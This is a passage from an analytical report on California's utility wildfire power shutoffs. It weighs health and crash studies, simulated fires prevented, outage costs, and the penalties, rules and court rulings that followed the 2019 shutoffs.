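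The researchers also found no link between hospital visits and the number of hours without power in the previous week. Batteries running out could still be the main danger, because a concentrator's battery runs out on the first day, and by the second its owner may already have gone to hospital, borrowed a generator or moved in with relatives. The measure of duration was imprecise too, because the researchers had to assume that everyone affected on a circuit was without power for the whole shutoff.

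### A second study, and the question of wind

*Emergency Department Visits During the Fall 2019 Public Safety Power Shutoff Events* (Harding, Berman and colleagues, 2026) compared whole counties on days with and without shutoffs between September 15 and November 30, 2019. The researchers measured each outage by the share of households that would have been without power for a full 24 hours. On days when that share exceeded 17.1 percent, emergency departments had 15 more visits for every 100,000 people aged 65 and over (9 to 21), a rise of about 10 percent. Visits by children under five didn't change. Visits by people of all ages rose by 2.5 per 100,000, which could be due to chance.

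Those days also had about two extra visits per 100,000 people for each of respiratory illness, heart and circulatory disease, injury, and mental or behavioural disorders. By contrast, Wilner and colleagues found no rise in heart or psychiatric visits.

Differences in method may explain the conflict. Harding and colleagues counted a visit under every diagnosis in the patient's record, while Wilner and colleagues used only the main one. If a man with heart disease came in because his oxygen had run out, Harding's team would count a heart visit as well as a respiratory one. Harding's team also chose not to adjust for active wildfires, because shutoffs are meant to prevent fires. But the Kincade Fire and its evacuations coincided with the shutoffs, and could have sent some people to hospital with chest pain or panic. On heart and psychiatric illness, Wilner and colleagues' study is more convincing.

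The two studies support each other on respiratory illness, as both found a rise in respiratory visits. Utilities cut power on dry, windy days, when dust might make lung disease worse even if the power stayed on. Wilner and colleagues adjusted for temperature and smoke but not wind, while Harding and colleagues adjusted for wind, temperature and rain but not smoke. It would therefore take a different error in each study to produce both results if the shutoffs had no effect.

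The COPD figures show little sign that advance notice makes planned shutoffs safer than ordinary outages, as it is meant to. Harding and colleagues cite research from New York, covering 2001 to 2013, in which COPD admissions rose by 30 percent on the day of a power outage. Wilner and colleagues estimate a similar rise, 29 percent, for severe shutoffs. The comparison is loose, since the two studies defined outages and visits differently.

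### The death of Robert Mardis

At about 3:30 a.m. on October 9, 2019, PG&E cut the power in Pollock Pines, a town in El Dorado County. Robert Mardis, 67, was staying there with his daughter, Marie Aldea. The outage stopped the machine that pumped air through a mask to keep his airways open while he slept. Aldea said he got up to reach his portable oxygen machine, collapsed, and died 12 minutes after the outage began, before the family could get to their generator, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Man, 67, died 12 minutes after PG&E cut power* (2019).

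The coroner's office performed an autopsy two days later and found that Mardis had died of severe coronary artery atherosclerosis, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the heart. It noted that he also had COPD. The El Dorado County Sheriff's Office's *Coroner Investigation* (2019) closed the case, stating that the outage "was not the cause of death". Aldea accepted that her father had been seriously ill but believed that he died sooner because of the outage.

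The timing of the death isn't strong evidence that the shutoff caused it. About 0.7 percent of Californians die in a typical year. At that rate, about 35 of the 1.84 million people who lost power in that shutoff would die on an ordinary day. The chance that at least one person in a group that size would die by coincidence within 12 minutes of losing power is about one in four.

The autopsy doesn't fully settle Aldea's claim either. It identified the disease that killed her father, but her claim was about the timing of his death. Waking without air and hurrying to another machine would strain a man with a bad heart and damaged lungs, and an autopsy can't easily show whether that strain brought on his death. The outage may have contributed, but nobody has shown that it did.

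Other deaths may have gone unnoticed. A coroner looks for a disease or an injury, and a death from lung disease during an outage can look like any other death from lung disease. The Commission's 2019 rules also did not require utilities to report every known case of harm.

### Road crashes

Opponents of SDG&E's 2009 plan warned that traffic signals and street lights would go out. Harding, Tarr and colleagues (2025) expected to find more crashes as a result. In *The association of Public Safety Power Shutoffs and motor vehicle crashes*, they examined 104,627 crashes in all 58 California counties between September 15 and November 30, 2019, adjusting for wind, rain, temperature, holidays and day of the week.

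Crashes did not increase during shutoffs. On the days when shutoffs affected the most customers in a county, the crash rate was 7 percent lower than on days without a shutoff (uncertainty range 2 to 12 percent). When the researchers instead measured shutoffs by the share of households affected, the crash rate at the highest level was 5 percent lower, but that difference could have been due to chance.

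People may have driven less, or driven more carefully. The researchers tested whether they drove less by recalculating the rates per mile of motorway driving in the 41 counties with traffic detectors. The estimates hardly changed, but none was statistically significant. The fall in crashes is therefore uncertain, though the study is fairly good evidence against a large rise across whole counties. It can't rule out more crashes at junctions with dead signals, because it didn't look at individual junctions.

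### Who is enrolled in medical baseline

A utility can give extra help only to people it knows about, and it mostly learns about them through medical baseline. In October 2019 SCE had more than 76,000 medical baseline customers and classed nearly 17,000 customers as "critical care", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Power outages leave those with disabilities especially vulnerable* (2019). According to the CalMatters article, at least 176,483 Californians depended on electricity for medical reasons, and they were unlikely to be on any register kept by their county, city or power company.

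Dividing one of these figures by the other wouldn't give an enrolment rate, because SCE counted households in its own territory, while the CalMatters figure is for individuals across the state. Medical baseline also covers medical needs other than powered devices, so a utility could have many households enrolled and still have failed to enrol many people who use oxygen.

The CalMatters figure may be too low. Wilner and colleagues cite estimates that 4.4 percent of Californians have COPD and that more than 10 percent of people with the disease rely on long-term oxygen. The state has about 30 million adults, so these estimates suggest that at least 130,000 people use oxygen for COPD, not counting those who use ventilators, powered wheelchairs or oxygen for other conditions.

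On January 7, 2025, SCE was considering cutting power to more than 400,000 customers, over 10,000 of them medically vulnerable, according to a California State Assembly hearing paper. PG&E missed hundreds of enrolled households in each of its two largest shutoffs of October 2019. PG&E's *Your guide to Public Safety Power Shutoffs* promises extra attempts to contact customers who rely on power for their health, but the company can do this only if it knows who they are.

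### What batteries and resource centres reach

SDG&E has more experience with shutoffs than the other utilities and offers a wide range of help. Its *2025 Public Safety Power Shutoff Post-Season Report* (2026) lists what the main programmes cost in 2025.

| Programme | Cost in 2025 |
|---|---|
| State incentives for home and business batteries (81 projects) | $4.73 million |
| Permanent backup power | $1.93 million |
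| Free portable batteries | $1.76 million |
| Rebates on generators and portable batteries | $0.67 million |
| Referrals through the 211 helpline | $0.52 million |
| Hotel stays | $83,000 |
| Accessible transport | $77,000 |

The battery incentives averaged about $58,000 a project and were not only for people with medical needs. The incentive programme stopped taking applications at the end of 2025.

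During the shutoff of January 7 to 16, 2025, SDG&E cut power to 15,103 customers, some of them more than once. Of these, 685 (less than 5 percent) had permanent backup through the company's programme. Temporary equipment supported another 296 customers, including 124 in the centre of the mountain town of Julian who shared a single generator.

Only 33 households asked for and received a portable battery during the shutoff. The company had already given batteries to some of the people most at risk, so this number doesn't necessarily mean that demand was low or that the company neglected people. Its free battery programme focuses on customers in high-threat districts who have already been through a shutoff and are either enrolled in medical baseline or have told the company that they have access and functional needs. A newly diagnosed patient facing a first shutoff could easily fall outside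 the programme.

SDG&E also opened 10 community resource centres during that shutoff, and 12 during another later in January, where residents can charge devices and get information. A centre is useful for charging a phone, but less so for a concentrator that runs for three or four hours on a charge, because its user would have to keep coming back. In the company's September 2025 survey, only 28 percent of respondents had heard of the centres, up from 23 percent in the previous report. Fewer knew about wellness checks (22 percent) or transport (14 percent), yet about 62 percent felt prepared for a shutoff.

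People with access and functional needs can get a free hotel room for the length of a shutoff, or a ride to a hotel or resource centre, if the 211 helpline refers them. The rides run from 5:30 a.m. to 11 p.m., so someone whose oxygen runs out at midnight would have to find another way to leave. They would also need a working phone to ask for help.

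## Whether the shutoffs prevented fires, and what they cost

Nobody can directly observe the fires a shutoff prevented. Analysts instead count the fallen wires and branches that crews find on shut-off lines, judge which would have caused sparks if the power had been on, and simulate the fires that might have followed. The estimates of what the autumn 2019 shutoffs prevented are very large, but they assume that every spark would have started a fire and that nobody would have fought it. Under more realistic assumptions, whether the largest shutoff was worth its cost depends mostly on how often a damaged line starts a fire.

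### Counting damage on dead lines

PG&E crews photograph each piece of damage and record its location. PG&E analysts then judge whether the damage would have caused arcing if the line had been live, and a senior operations director makes the final yes-or-no decision. A typical yes is a branch lying across two bare wires, or a bare wire touching the ground.

PG&E's public damage counts grew over time. *PG&E Says Shutoffs Likely Avoided Arcing* (Laezman, 2019) describes an October 30 court filing that listed more than 115 cases of damage, 56 of them likely to have caused arcing. *PG&E Claims Power Blackouts Helped to Limit Fires* (California Insider, 2019) reports that the company later counted 260 cases in which trees or limbs had damaged lines during the October shutoffs, 190 of them likely to cause sparks. The data PG&E gave the Commission's consultant for three October shutoffs contain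 655 cases. The counts differ partly because PG&E made the court filing before it had restored all the power and because the second count covers only damage from trees and limbs, but these sources don't fully explain the difference.

The counts can also be too low. SCE pointed out that a branch may blow against a dead line and fall away without leaving a mark, even though the same contact would have caused an arc on a live line.

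### The Technosylva simulations

In late 2019 the Commission's safety staff hired Technosylva, a company that makes wildfire-modelling software, to estimate what might have burned. The Commission announced a public meeting for March 26, 2021, to present the results (CPUC 2021), and published five reports that July. In a covering letter, the staff said they had not independently validated the findings and that publishing them was not an endorsement.

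Technosylva's *2019 PSPS Event Wildfire Risk Analysis Report* (2021) on PG&E's largest shutoff explains the method, which is much the same for all the utilities. Technosylva simulated a fire at each place where the utility thought a live line would have arced, and calculated how the fire would spread over 24 hours given the slope, vegetation, moisture and wind. It ran about 100 versions of each fire with different wind speeds and fuel moisture, averaged the results, and counted the buildings and residents the fire would affect.

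| Shutoff | Damage cases | Treated as likely to arc | Fires simulated | Buildings affected | People affected | Acres burned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PG&E, October 9–12 | 193 | 116 | 114 | 18,819 | 36,015 | 274,977 |
| PG&E, October 23–25 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 4,159 | 5,386 | 61,361 |
| PG&E, from October 26 | 441 | 441 | 422 | 257,570 | 421,271 | 3,056,346 |
| SCE, September–November | 64 | 55 | 54 | 25,434 | 55,982 | 365,786 |
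| SDG&E, October 20–November 1 | 15 | 15 | 13 | 35,112 | 34,471 | 327,277 |

The October 23 figures come from Technosylva's *PSPS 2019 Event Wildfire Risk Analysis*, which covers PG&E's smaller shutoffs. Technosylva left out a few cases because they lay outside the shutoff areas or had nothing nearby to burn. Technosylva's report on the October 9 shutoff also gives higher totals in its text (22,400 buildings, for example), but its conclusions match the table.

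PG&E's last October shutoff accounts for about three-quarters of the buildings. It had almost four times as many simulated fires as the October 9 shutoff, and the average fire affected 610 buildings, compared with 165. The wind was much stronger, with gusts of more than 100 mph.

In some shutoffs, a few fires account for most of the losses. In San Diego, the five worst account for 80 percent of the buildings, and the worst alone for 32 percent. For SCE, the 11 fires Technosylva rated most significant account for 86 percent. In PG&E's October 9 shutoff, 20 of the 114 fires account for 67 percent of the people affected. In the last October shutoff, by contrast, the ten fires Technosylva listed as most significant account for only 13 percent of the buildings, so the total depends on the assumptions common to all 422 fires rather than on a few extreme cases.

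### Why the simulated losses are too high

Technosylva assumed that every case of likely arcing would start a fire. It acknowledged that this was a simplification, because the chance of ignition depends on the type of damage and the nearby vegetation, and recommended replacing the yes-or-no judgement with a probability.

PG&E also judged for itself which damage was likely to arc, and Technosylva had no other information about which damage was dangerous. PG&E rejected 40 percent of the cases from October 9 as unlikely to arc, but Technosylva treated all 441 cases from the last October shutoff as possible ignition points. If PG&E had rejected the same share of those, about 265 would have remained. Either PG&E had already removed the harmless cases from the list, or somebody applied a much looser standard. SCE told Technosylva that it had no formal method for judging arcing and relied on photographs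 and the opinions of experienced staff.

The simulations include no firefighting, but Technosylva rated how hard each fire would be to stop at the start, from 1 (low) to 5 (extreme). Most of the worst fires scored 4 or 5, so crews might well have failed to contain them. But one of them, a Sonoma County fire that affected 5,344 buildings, scored only 2, so firefighters would have had a good chance of stopping it early.

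Technosylva could also move the start of a simulated fire by up to about 12 hours, to a time when the weather would make it more harmful, as long as the power was still off. This clearly raises the estimated losses. In the October 9 simulations, the modelled wind was also usually stronger than the wind at the nearest weather station, though the model wasn't necessarily wrong, because stations can miss local gusts.

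Some land seems to be counted more than once in the PG&E totals. When one simulated fire burned through the starting point of another, Technosylva dropped the second from its list of the worst fires. But the overall total for the last October shutoff equals the average fire size multiplied by all 422 fires, which suggests that it still includes the overlapping ones. That total, 3.06 million acres, is about six times the area that burned in the Southern California fires of October 2007. For SCE, Technosylva removed overlapping fires before adding up the losses.

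Some of the buildings counted as affected might also have survived. The simulated fires in the last October shutoff affected 84 buildings for every 1,000 acres. The Kincade Fire destroyed about five per 1,000 acres, and the Witch and Guejito fires of 2007 about eight. Murillo reports that the Camp Fire destroyed more than 18,000 structures on 153,000 acres, or about 118 per 1,000. The simulated figure is therefore possible for a fire that runs straight into a town, but too high for an average across hundreds of fires.

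The method could also underestimate the damage that the shutoffs prevented. Its simulations stop after 24 hours, while the Kincade Fire burned for 13 days. And if many lines had started fires on the same night, there might not have been enough crews to fight them all.

Technosylva concluded that cutting the power seemed reasonable in the last October shutoff. Its figures can't support that conclusion by themselves, because it deliberately left out the harm the outages did. It also had some interest in showing that its software was useful, since all three large utilities had access to it. In PG&E's *Why We Do PSPS* (2023), the head of meteorology says the company runs the same kind of simulation after every shutoff.

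### How often does damage start a fire?

SDG&E's records from 2000 to mid-2011 list about one possible fire for every 75 failures in strong wind. At that rate, the 422 damaged places in the last October shutoff might have started about six fires.

Six is probably too low, because SDG&E's list included failures in damp weather and failures that produced no arc, while the 422 cases supposedly all could have produced arcs in very dry, windy conditions. But 422 is certainly too high, because some sparks would have landed on bare ground or gone out. In other cases a fuse or circuit breaker would have cut the current, possibly before anything caught fire.

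The Kincade Fire shows that the danger was real. PG&E left one transmission line on during the October 23 shutoff, and the resulting fire burned more land than all 21 simulated fires from that shutoff combined. But one case can't show how often lines left on would have started fires. PG&E told a court that no wildfire its distribution lines might have started in 2019 had killed anyone or destroyed a structure. This is weak evidence that the shutoffs worked, since a year without such a fire could also be luck. PG&E's claim also excludes fires started by transmission lines, including the Kincade Fire.

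### Did people without power start fires?

The Commission's first test in 2009 was whether a shutoff would reduce the total number of fires, including those started by candles, stoves and generators. Technosylva's reports provide some indirect evidence. Using a database shared by fire agencies, Technosylva counted 28 wildfires inside PG&E's shutoff areas from October 9 to 12, and 54 from October 26 to 29. The reports don't give the fires' causes, so people without power could have started anywhere from none to nearly all of them.

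Even so, the totals set a rough limit on how many wildfires customers without power could have started. SDG&E's 2009 data implied that its plan would cause as many wildfires as it prevented if customers started one for every 32,000 customer-days without power. In PG&E's last October shutoff, 967,700 customers lost power for an average of 55 hours, or about 2.2 million customer-days. At that rate, they would have started about 69 wildfires. The agencies recorded 54 from all causes, including vehicles, campfires and arson.

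This suggests that the Commission's fear was exaggerated, but doesn't prove it. The database leaves out many fires that local departments handle, and most customers live in the areas those departments cover. It also wouldn't include a candle fire that destroyed a house but didn't start a wildfire. The count ends on October 29, but some customers had no power until November 1.

If at least 13 percent of the 422 damaged places would have started a fire with the power on, the shutoff prevented more fires than the database recorded in the area from all causes, and it almost certainly passed the first test. If the rate was one in 75, six fires from candles or generators would have cancelled out the benefit under the Commission's method, which counts every fire equally.

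### What an hour without power costs

The Commission's second test was whether the benefits outweighed the harms. Putting a price on the harms means choosing a value for an hour without electricity. That value can come from asking customers what they would pay to avoid an outage, or from estimating the sales and production that businesses lose.

These methods can produce very different estimates for the same shutoff. A factory may make up lost production the following week, but a restaurant can't make up missed dinners. Food spoils only once, so an hourly cost estimated from a short outage can be badly wrong for a three-day one. Advance notice lowers the cost for anyone who can reschedule work or move stock.

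The total depends most on the cost assumed for businesses, even though they are a small minority of customers. In PG&E's October 9 shutoff, residential customers outnumbered business customers by about eight to one. If an hour without power costs a household $5 and a business $50, the average across all these customers is about $10 an hour. If it costs a business $400 instead, the average is about $50. Two analysts who agree about households could therefore differ fivefold on the total.

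PG&E's $100 credit to households was compensation for a badly run shutoff, so it is not a good guide to the real cost. Over a 55-hour outage, it would come to less than $2 an hour.

### A worked comparison

MGRA (2021), the Mussey Grade Road Alliance that opposed SDG&E's 2009 plan, listed what a proper comparison would need. Among other things, it called for the frequency of dangerous wind, the sizes of the fires that follow, and the harm from the outage itself. A much simpler version for PG&E's last October shutoff needs only a few assumptions:

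- The shutoff cost customers either $10 or $50 an hour on average. For 967,700 customers and 55 hours, that is $0.53 billion or $2.7 billion.
- If a simulated fire had really started, a tenth of the buildings it affected would have burned down. This gives a density of destruction close to that of the Witch and Guejito fires.
- Each destroyed building represents a loss of $1 million, including its contents and the cost of fighting the fire.
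- Every damaged place had the same chance of starting a fire.

| Chance that damage starts a fire | Fires prevented | Buildings saved | Loss avoided | Worth it at $10 an hour? | Worth it at $50 an hour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 75 | 6 | 340 | $0.34 billion | No | No |
| 1 in 20 | 21 | 1,300 | $1.3 billion | Yes | No |
| 1 in 5 | 84 | 5,200 | $5.2 billion | Yes | Yes |

At the lower hourly cost, the shutoff breaks even if about one in 48 damaged places would have started a fire, and at the higher cost, if about one in ten would have. Both rates are plausible, because the chance of ignition could be anywhere from about 1 percent to well above 20 percent. That chance matters more than the hourly cost, since the two cost estimates differ only by a factor of five.

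If 5 percent of the buildings burned instead of 10, the damaged lines would have to start fires twice as often for the shutoff to break even. If one of the fires had destroyed a town as the Camp Fire did, the same assumptions would put the loss at about $18 billion for buildings alone, several times the higher estimate of what the shutoff cost. Valuing each of the Camp Fire's 85 deaths at $10 million would add less than $1 billion. The comparison leaves out smoke from the fires, and the hourly cost of the outage may not capture medical harm.

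These are averages, and a shutoff that is worthwhile on average may still prevent nothing serious most of the time. In the October 9 simulations, 20 fires account for two-thirds of the people affected. If each had a 2 percent chance of starting, there is about a two-in-three chance that none of them would have started with the power on. In that case, the shutoff could still have been the right decision, even though most customers would have lost power for no benefit that anyone could identify afterwards.

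The comparison is also between a full shutoff and none, when PG&E could have left some lines on. In the last October shutoff, 27 percent of the simulated fires affected fewer than 100 people, and in the October 9 shutoff 47 percent did. Technosylva concluded that cutting power in some of these areas might not be worthwhile. That conclusion depends partly on the 24-hour limit, since a fire in an unpopulated area may reach a town on the second day, and partly on whether PG&E could switch those lines off separately. Where it could, a smaller shutoff would probably have kept most of the benefit at a lower cost. The Alliance made a similar proposal in 2021, to cut power only when the wildfire risk is severe and to strengthen the lines so that they can stay on in moderate wind.

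## Penalties, lawsuits and stricter rules, 2020 to 2023

In June 2021 the Commission found that all three large utilities had cut power in late 2019 without properly weighing the harm an outage would do. Decision 21-06-014 barred the utilities from charging customers for revenue lost in future shutoffs. In a separate case, the Commission penalised PG&E $106 million, mostly for failing to warn people. A customer sued over the outages themselves, but the California Supreme Court ruled against him in 2023, holding that his case would interfere with the Commission's authority.

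### What the utilities had not weighed

The Utility Reform Network asked the utilities for the analysis behind their shutoffs and concluded that PG&E and SDG&E had done no cost-benefit analysis and had no working papers. The administrative law judge's draft that went to the vote, *Decision Addressing the Late 2019 Public Safety Power Shutoffs* (DeAngelis, 2021), called this evidence particularly persuasive and noted that the utilities barely contested it. The utilities had studied the danger of fire but largely ignored the risks to schoolchildren, businesses and people who depend on electricity for medical reasons.

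The Commission also found that the utilities hadn't shown they used shutoffs as a last resort. PG&E had described alternatives in only one of its 2019 reports, which mentioned clearing about 1,200 hazardous trees, patrolling transmission lines beforehand, turning off reclosers and dividing circuits. SCE said it had exhausted all other options but didn't explain how. SDG&E replied that most alternatives involve strengthening lines, which takes longer. This is a fair point, since a company can't do that work two days before a windstorm. The Commission inferred from the lack of detail in the reports that the utilities hadn't considered alternatives properly, but they may have considered them carefully and described them badly.

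The Commission thought proper weighing might have led to fewer or more targeted shutoffs. This is plausible, especially in areas where a fire would have threatened few people, but the decision didn't identify any shutoff that a utility should have cancelled.

Some findings concerned only one company. According to CPUC (2021), SCE had published illegible maps and failed to give shutoff information in languages other than English, and SDG&E hadn't done enough to establish round-the-clock contacts at critical facilities.

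### The bar on recovering lost revenue

The Commission sets the total revenue each utility may collect. If a utility sells less electricity than forecast, it can normally recover the difference from customers by raising later rates. A shutoff therefore cost the utility little or no revenue in the end.

Decision 21-06-014 ended this for shutoffs that happened after the decision took effect in June 2021. The ban has no set end date and applies to each utility until it demonstrates "improvements in identifying, evaluating, weighing, and reporting public harm" when it decides whether to cut power. The decision doesn't define how much improvement is enough. Utilities can still charge customers for the cost of running shutoffs, including training, staff and outreach.

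Many parties had asked for large fines instead. DeAngelis called the utilities' weighing of public risks "grossly deficient and even non-existent", but was reluctant to fine companies that were responding to dangerous weather. Losing revenue during every future shutoff would give them a continuing reason to make shutoffs smaller.

The amounts are small, though. PG&E estimated that shutoffs cost it $13.8 million in revenue in 2019 and $4.9 million in 2020. SCE estimated about $0.5 million for each year, and SDG&E estimated $0.2 million and $0.4 million. At an average of $10 an hour per customer, the lower of the two costs used earlier, PG&E's last shutoff of October 2019 alone cost its customers about $530 million. PG&E's lost revenue for all of 2019 was less than 3 percent of that.

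The Commission took two more years to settle how to calculate the lost revenue. In May 2023, it circulated two drafts that used the same method (CPUC, 2023). An administrative law judge wanted to keep considering whether the utilities should also return revenue from the 2019 shutoffs. Commissioner John Reynolds wanted to close the case because the 2021 decision covered only later shutoffs. The bar was still in force in July 2025, when the Commission applied it to PG&E's 2021 shutoffs (CPUC, 2025).

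### How the $106 million adds up

An administrative law judge issued the penalty decision against PG&E in May 2021. The Commission approved the final version on September 23, according to Skala's *Disposition Letter for PG&E AL 6399-E*. The CPUC's May decision shows how the judge calculated the penalty.

| Violation or remedy | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Website failure, October 9–12 | 4 days at $100,000, plus $518,000 in website costs | $918,000 |
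| Inaccurate online maps, October 9–12 | 4 days at $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Data portals without the right information | 4 local governments at $25,000 | $100,000 |
| Customers not warned, first shutoff | 22,000 at $600 | $13.2 million |
| Customers not warned, later two shutoffs | 28,000 at $3,000 | $84 million |
| Lost sales to customers without proper notice | Estimated electricity charges | $985,000 |
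| Medical baseline customers not warned, first shutoff | 600 at $2,000 | $1.2 million |
| Medical baseline customers not warned, later two shutoffs | 520 at $10,000 | $5.2 million |
| Total | | $106.003 million |

The judge fined PG&E five times as much for each missed warning in the later shutoffs because the company knew by then that its warning system was missing people.

The judge then subtracted the $86 million that PG&E had credited to customers at the governor's demand, which left $20.003 million for shareholders to pay. Of this, $12.185 million went to bill credits for customers in the affected areas and $6.4 million to credits for medical baseline customers there. The remaining $1.418 million went to a programme that helps people with disabilities get portable batteries.

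The offset cut the penalty by about four-fifths. It is hard to justify in full because PG&E had given the credits to households and small businesses whether or not it had warned them.

PG&E had argued for no penalty. It said it lacked contact details for more than 40 percent of the customers it failed to notify, and that regulators shouldn't punish a utility for falling short of perfection. But it conceded that The Utility Reform Network's proposed penalty of $21.7 million was within a reasonable range, and the net penalty was slightly lower. The Commission's Public Advocates Office had asked for $165.7 million, including $102.2 million for switches that would let PG&E black out smaller areas.

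A group of local governments asked for $100,000 for each city or county that had opened its emergency centre, an estimated $19.6 million in all. The judge refused because the evidence didn't connect those costs closely enough to the violations. The net penalty equalled less than ten hours of PG&E's authorised revenue for 2019, which was about $18.2 billion. The company acknowledged that it "fell short of what our customers expect and deserve", KTVU reported in *CPUC fines PG&E $106M for 2019 shutoffs, website unavailability*.

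### Smaller penalties for later shutoffs

Decision 21-06-014 sanctioned SCE and SDG&E financially for the 2019 shutoffs by barring them from recovering future revenue, but it didn't fine them. For the 2020 shutoffs, the Commission's staff proposed fines of $12 million for PG&E, $10 million for SCE and $24,000 for SDG&E. SCE called the order against it counter-productive, according to CBS News' *PG&E Among California Utilities Fined $22M Over 2020 Power Shutoffs*.

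SDG&E accepted its fine, while SCE and PG&E challenged theirs and settled for less. CPUC's *Resolution SED-12 Approving Administrative Consent Order and Agreement* (2024) lists the results. SCE settled for $7 million, including $6 million in shutoff costs that it agreed not to recover from customers. PG&E settled for $8 million, of which $7.5 million paid for an independent safety monitor.

For most of these cases the resolution also gives the number of customers or notices missed, so the penalties can be compared.

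| Utility and year of shutoffs | Missed | Penalty | Penalty for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCE, 2020 | 25,573 customers | $7 million | $274 |
| SDG&E, 2020 | 49 customers | $24,000 | $490 |
| SDG&E, 2021 | 6,983 customers | $70,830 | $10 |
| PG&E, 2021 | 146,110 notices | $1.75 million | $12 |

PG&E's penalty for 2019 had been at least $600 for each customer it didn't warn. The 2021 failures were probably less serious, because about three-quarters of the notices PG&E missed were due when the power went off or came back, and CPUC found no evidence that the failures had harmed anyone. But PG&E partly blamed its reluctance to disturb customers at unsocial hours, which had also affected when it sent warnings in 2019. A penalty of $12 a notice gives a company little reason to change this habit.

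### Restoring power, practising and finding people at risk

The Commission also tightened its rules, through Decision 20-05-051 in May 2020 and Decision 21-06-034 in June 2021.

Under the 2020 decision, a utility must restore power within 24 hours after the shutoff conditions end, unless that would be unsafe, and must explain why any circuit takes longer. An outage can still last several days without breaking the rule, because the limit doesn't count the hours of dangerous weather. The limit is fairly demanding even so, because if the wind drops at sunset, waiting for daylight and then patrolling the lines leaves little time for repairs.

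Utilities must also rehearse shutoffs before the fire season with emergency agencies, telephone companies and representatives of people with access and functional needs. Since 2021 they have had to hold at least two exercises a year. In one, staff talk through a scenario, and in the other they act it out in real time without cutting power. PG&E's untested website and mapping methods failed in October 2019, and a realistic exercise might have exposed both problems beforehand.

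The rules on access and functional needs require each utility to file an annual support plan and regular progress reports. Each utility must also look beyond its medical baseline list for people who need electricity to stay alive, which addresses the biggest gap in the earlier rules. But it still has to find people who have never told it about their condition.

The Commission also required utilities to explain in much more detail how they weigh the harm of an outage against the danger of fire. Under the 2020 decision, post-event reports had to describe the factors behind starting, continuing and ending a shutoff, and explain why it was a last resort. In 2021, Decision 21-06-014 also required utilities to "identify and quantify" the risks and harms to customers, other residents and the general public, and to explain their risk models and the threshold they used. Commission staff prepared a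 standard template so that readers could compare reports.

These requirements make it harder for a utility to use general statements to hide that it has done no analysis. But Decision 21-06-014 did not set a value for the harm of an hour without power, so a utility can make almost any shutoff look worthwhile by choosing a low one.

According to the CPUC staff compendium, the commission's *Decision Adopting Phase 3 Revised and Additional Guidelines and Rules* (2021) also renamed the staff's review of each shutoff a "compliance review", because the review doesn't cover whether the utility should have cut the power at all.

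### Gantner v. PG&E

Anthony Gantner sued PG&E in 2019 on behalf of Californians who had lost power that autumn. He sought $2.5 billion for spoiled food, lost business, lack of running water and other harms. He argued that PG&E had made the shutoffs necessary by neglecting its grid for decades, but he didn't claim that they broke the Commission's rules.

Section 2106 of the Public Utilities Code lets people sue a utility for unlawful acts, but section 1759 prevents trial courts from interfering with the Commission's official duties. Under earlier cases, section 1759 bars a lawsuit if the Commission had authority over the matter and had used it, and if the lawsuit would interfere with that authority. Gantner and PG&E disagreed only about whether Gantner's lawsuit would interfere. Two federal courts ruled for PG&E, and a federal appeals court then asked the California Supreme Court to interpret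 the state law.

On November 20, 2023, the court unanimously held that section 1759 barred the suit. The court's opinion, *Gantner v. PG&E Corp* (Liu, 2023), reasoned that all the harm Gantner described came from the outages themselves, which the Commission allows when their safety benefits exceed their harms. If utilities had to pay damages for shutoffs that followed the rules, they might weigh their own liability as well as public safety when deciding whether to cut power.

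Gantner replied that the Commission's rules already forbid utilities from considering that liability, so awarding damages couldn't interfere with the rules. The court assumed he was right about the rules but thought damages would make utilities more likely to consider liability anyway. It added that lawsuits could interfere with the Commission's decisions on rates, either through legal costs or by pushing utilities to improve their lines faster than those rates allowed for.

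The court also objected that a jury would have to review for itself why PG&E cut the power and whether it could have avoided doing so. Gantner, for example, alleged that gusts in one shutoff stayed well below a 92-mph threshold set by the Commission. The Commission told the court that it had declined to make wind speed decisive. The dispute resembled the argument about pole strength that the Commission had left unsettled in 2012.

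The court had some reason to worry that liability would affect a company's decisions on the day. Under Gantner's theory, a company with badly maintained lines would owe damages if it cut the power, but might owe nothing if it left the lines on and no fire started. It could therefore hesitate when a shutoff was most needed.

The objection to a second review is weaker. Liu acknowledged that the Commission's reviews focus on conditions at the time of a shutoff, and that its rules don't list past mismanagement as a factor for utilities to consider. A jury would therefore have examined past mismanagement, which those reviews mostly leave out. The Commission had investigated the 2019 shutoffs at length, but mainly to see whether the utilities had followed its rules on notice, coordination and weighing harm.

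Former Commission president Loretta Lynch, former administrative law judge Steven Weissman and law professor Seth Davis supported Gantner in a joint brief. The Commission supported PG&E.

### What customers can still do

A customer who thinks a utility's neglect caused a shutoff can file a complaint with the Commission, ask it for an order against the utility, or take part when it writes new rules. The public can also comment on the utility's annual wildfire plan, which covers maintenance. The Commission can fine the utility, change its rates or order bill credits, but it can't award damages for spoiled food, lost wages or injuries. The court accepted that some people might therefore get no compensation, and said they should raise that with the legislature.

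The court didn't decide whether a customer could sue over a shutoff that was negligent and broke the Commission's rules, such as one without the required warning. It also left open a narrower claim about poor maintenance, if it didn't conflict with the rules on shutoffs. PG&E had argued that its Tariff Rule 14 protects it whenever, in its "sole opinion", public safety requires an outage. The court didn't rule on that argument either, so a customer might still lose even if section 1759 didn't bar the suit.

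### Who pays for a fire and who pays for an outage

Under inverse condemnation, a utility may have to pay for a fire its lines start even if it was careful. After *Gantner*, it usually doesn't have to pay for harm from a shutoff that follows the rules. Critics of the utilities see this difference as a reason to expect too many shutoffs.

Suppose a shutoff as large as PG&E's last one in October 2019 would cost customers $500 million and remove a 1 percent chance of a $10 billion fire. The expected fire loss is $100 million, so on these figures the power should stay on. But a company that would have to pay for the fire saves an expected $100 million by cutting the power and loses only about $7 million in sales, based on The Utility Reform Network's estimate of $3.23 a day for an average customer's electricity in October.

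The Wildfire Fund, which the legislature created in July 2019 through Assembly Bill 1054, reduces what a utility can lose from a fire. Shareholders and customers each provide about half of its $21 billion. When a participating utility's equipment starts a fire, the fund covers eligible claims above roughly the first $1 billion in a year. Unless the Commission decides that the company acted prudently, the company must repay some or all of the money, usually up to a cap based on the size of its investment in the grid. The fund doesn't compensate people for shutoffs.

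In the example, a prudent company would now bear at most about $1 billion of the $10 billion loss, and insurance might cover much of that. Its expected saving from the shutoff falls from $100 million to $10 million or less, which is much closer to the $7 million in lost sales. The fund therefore gives a company that is confident of being found prudent a much weaker financial incentive to shut off power.

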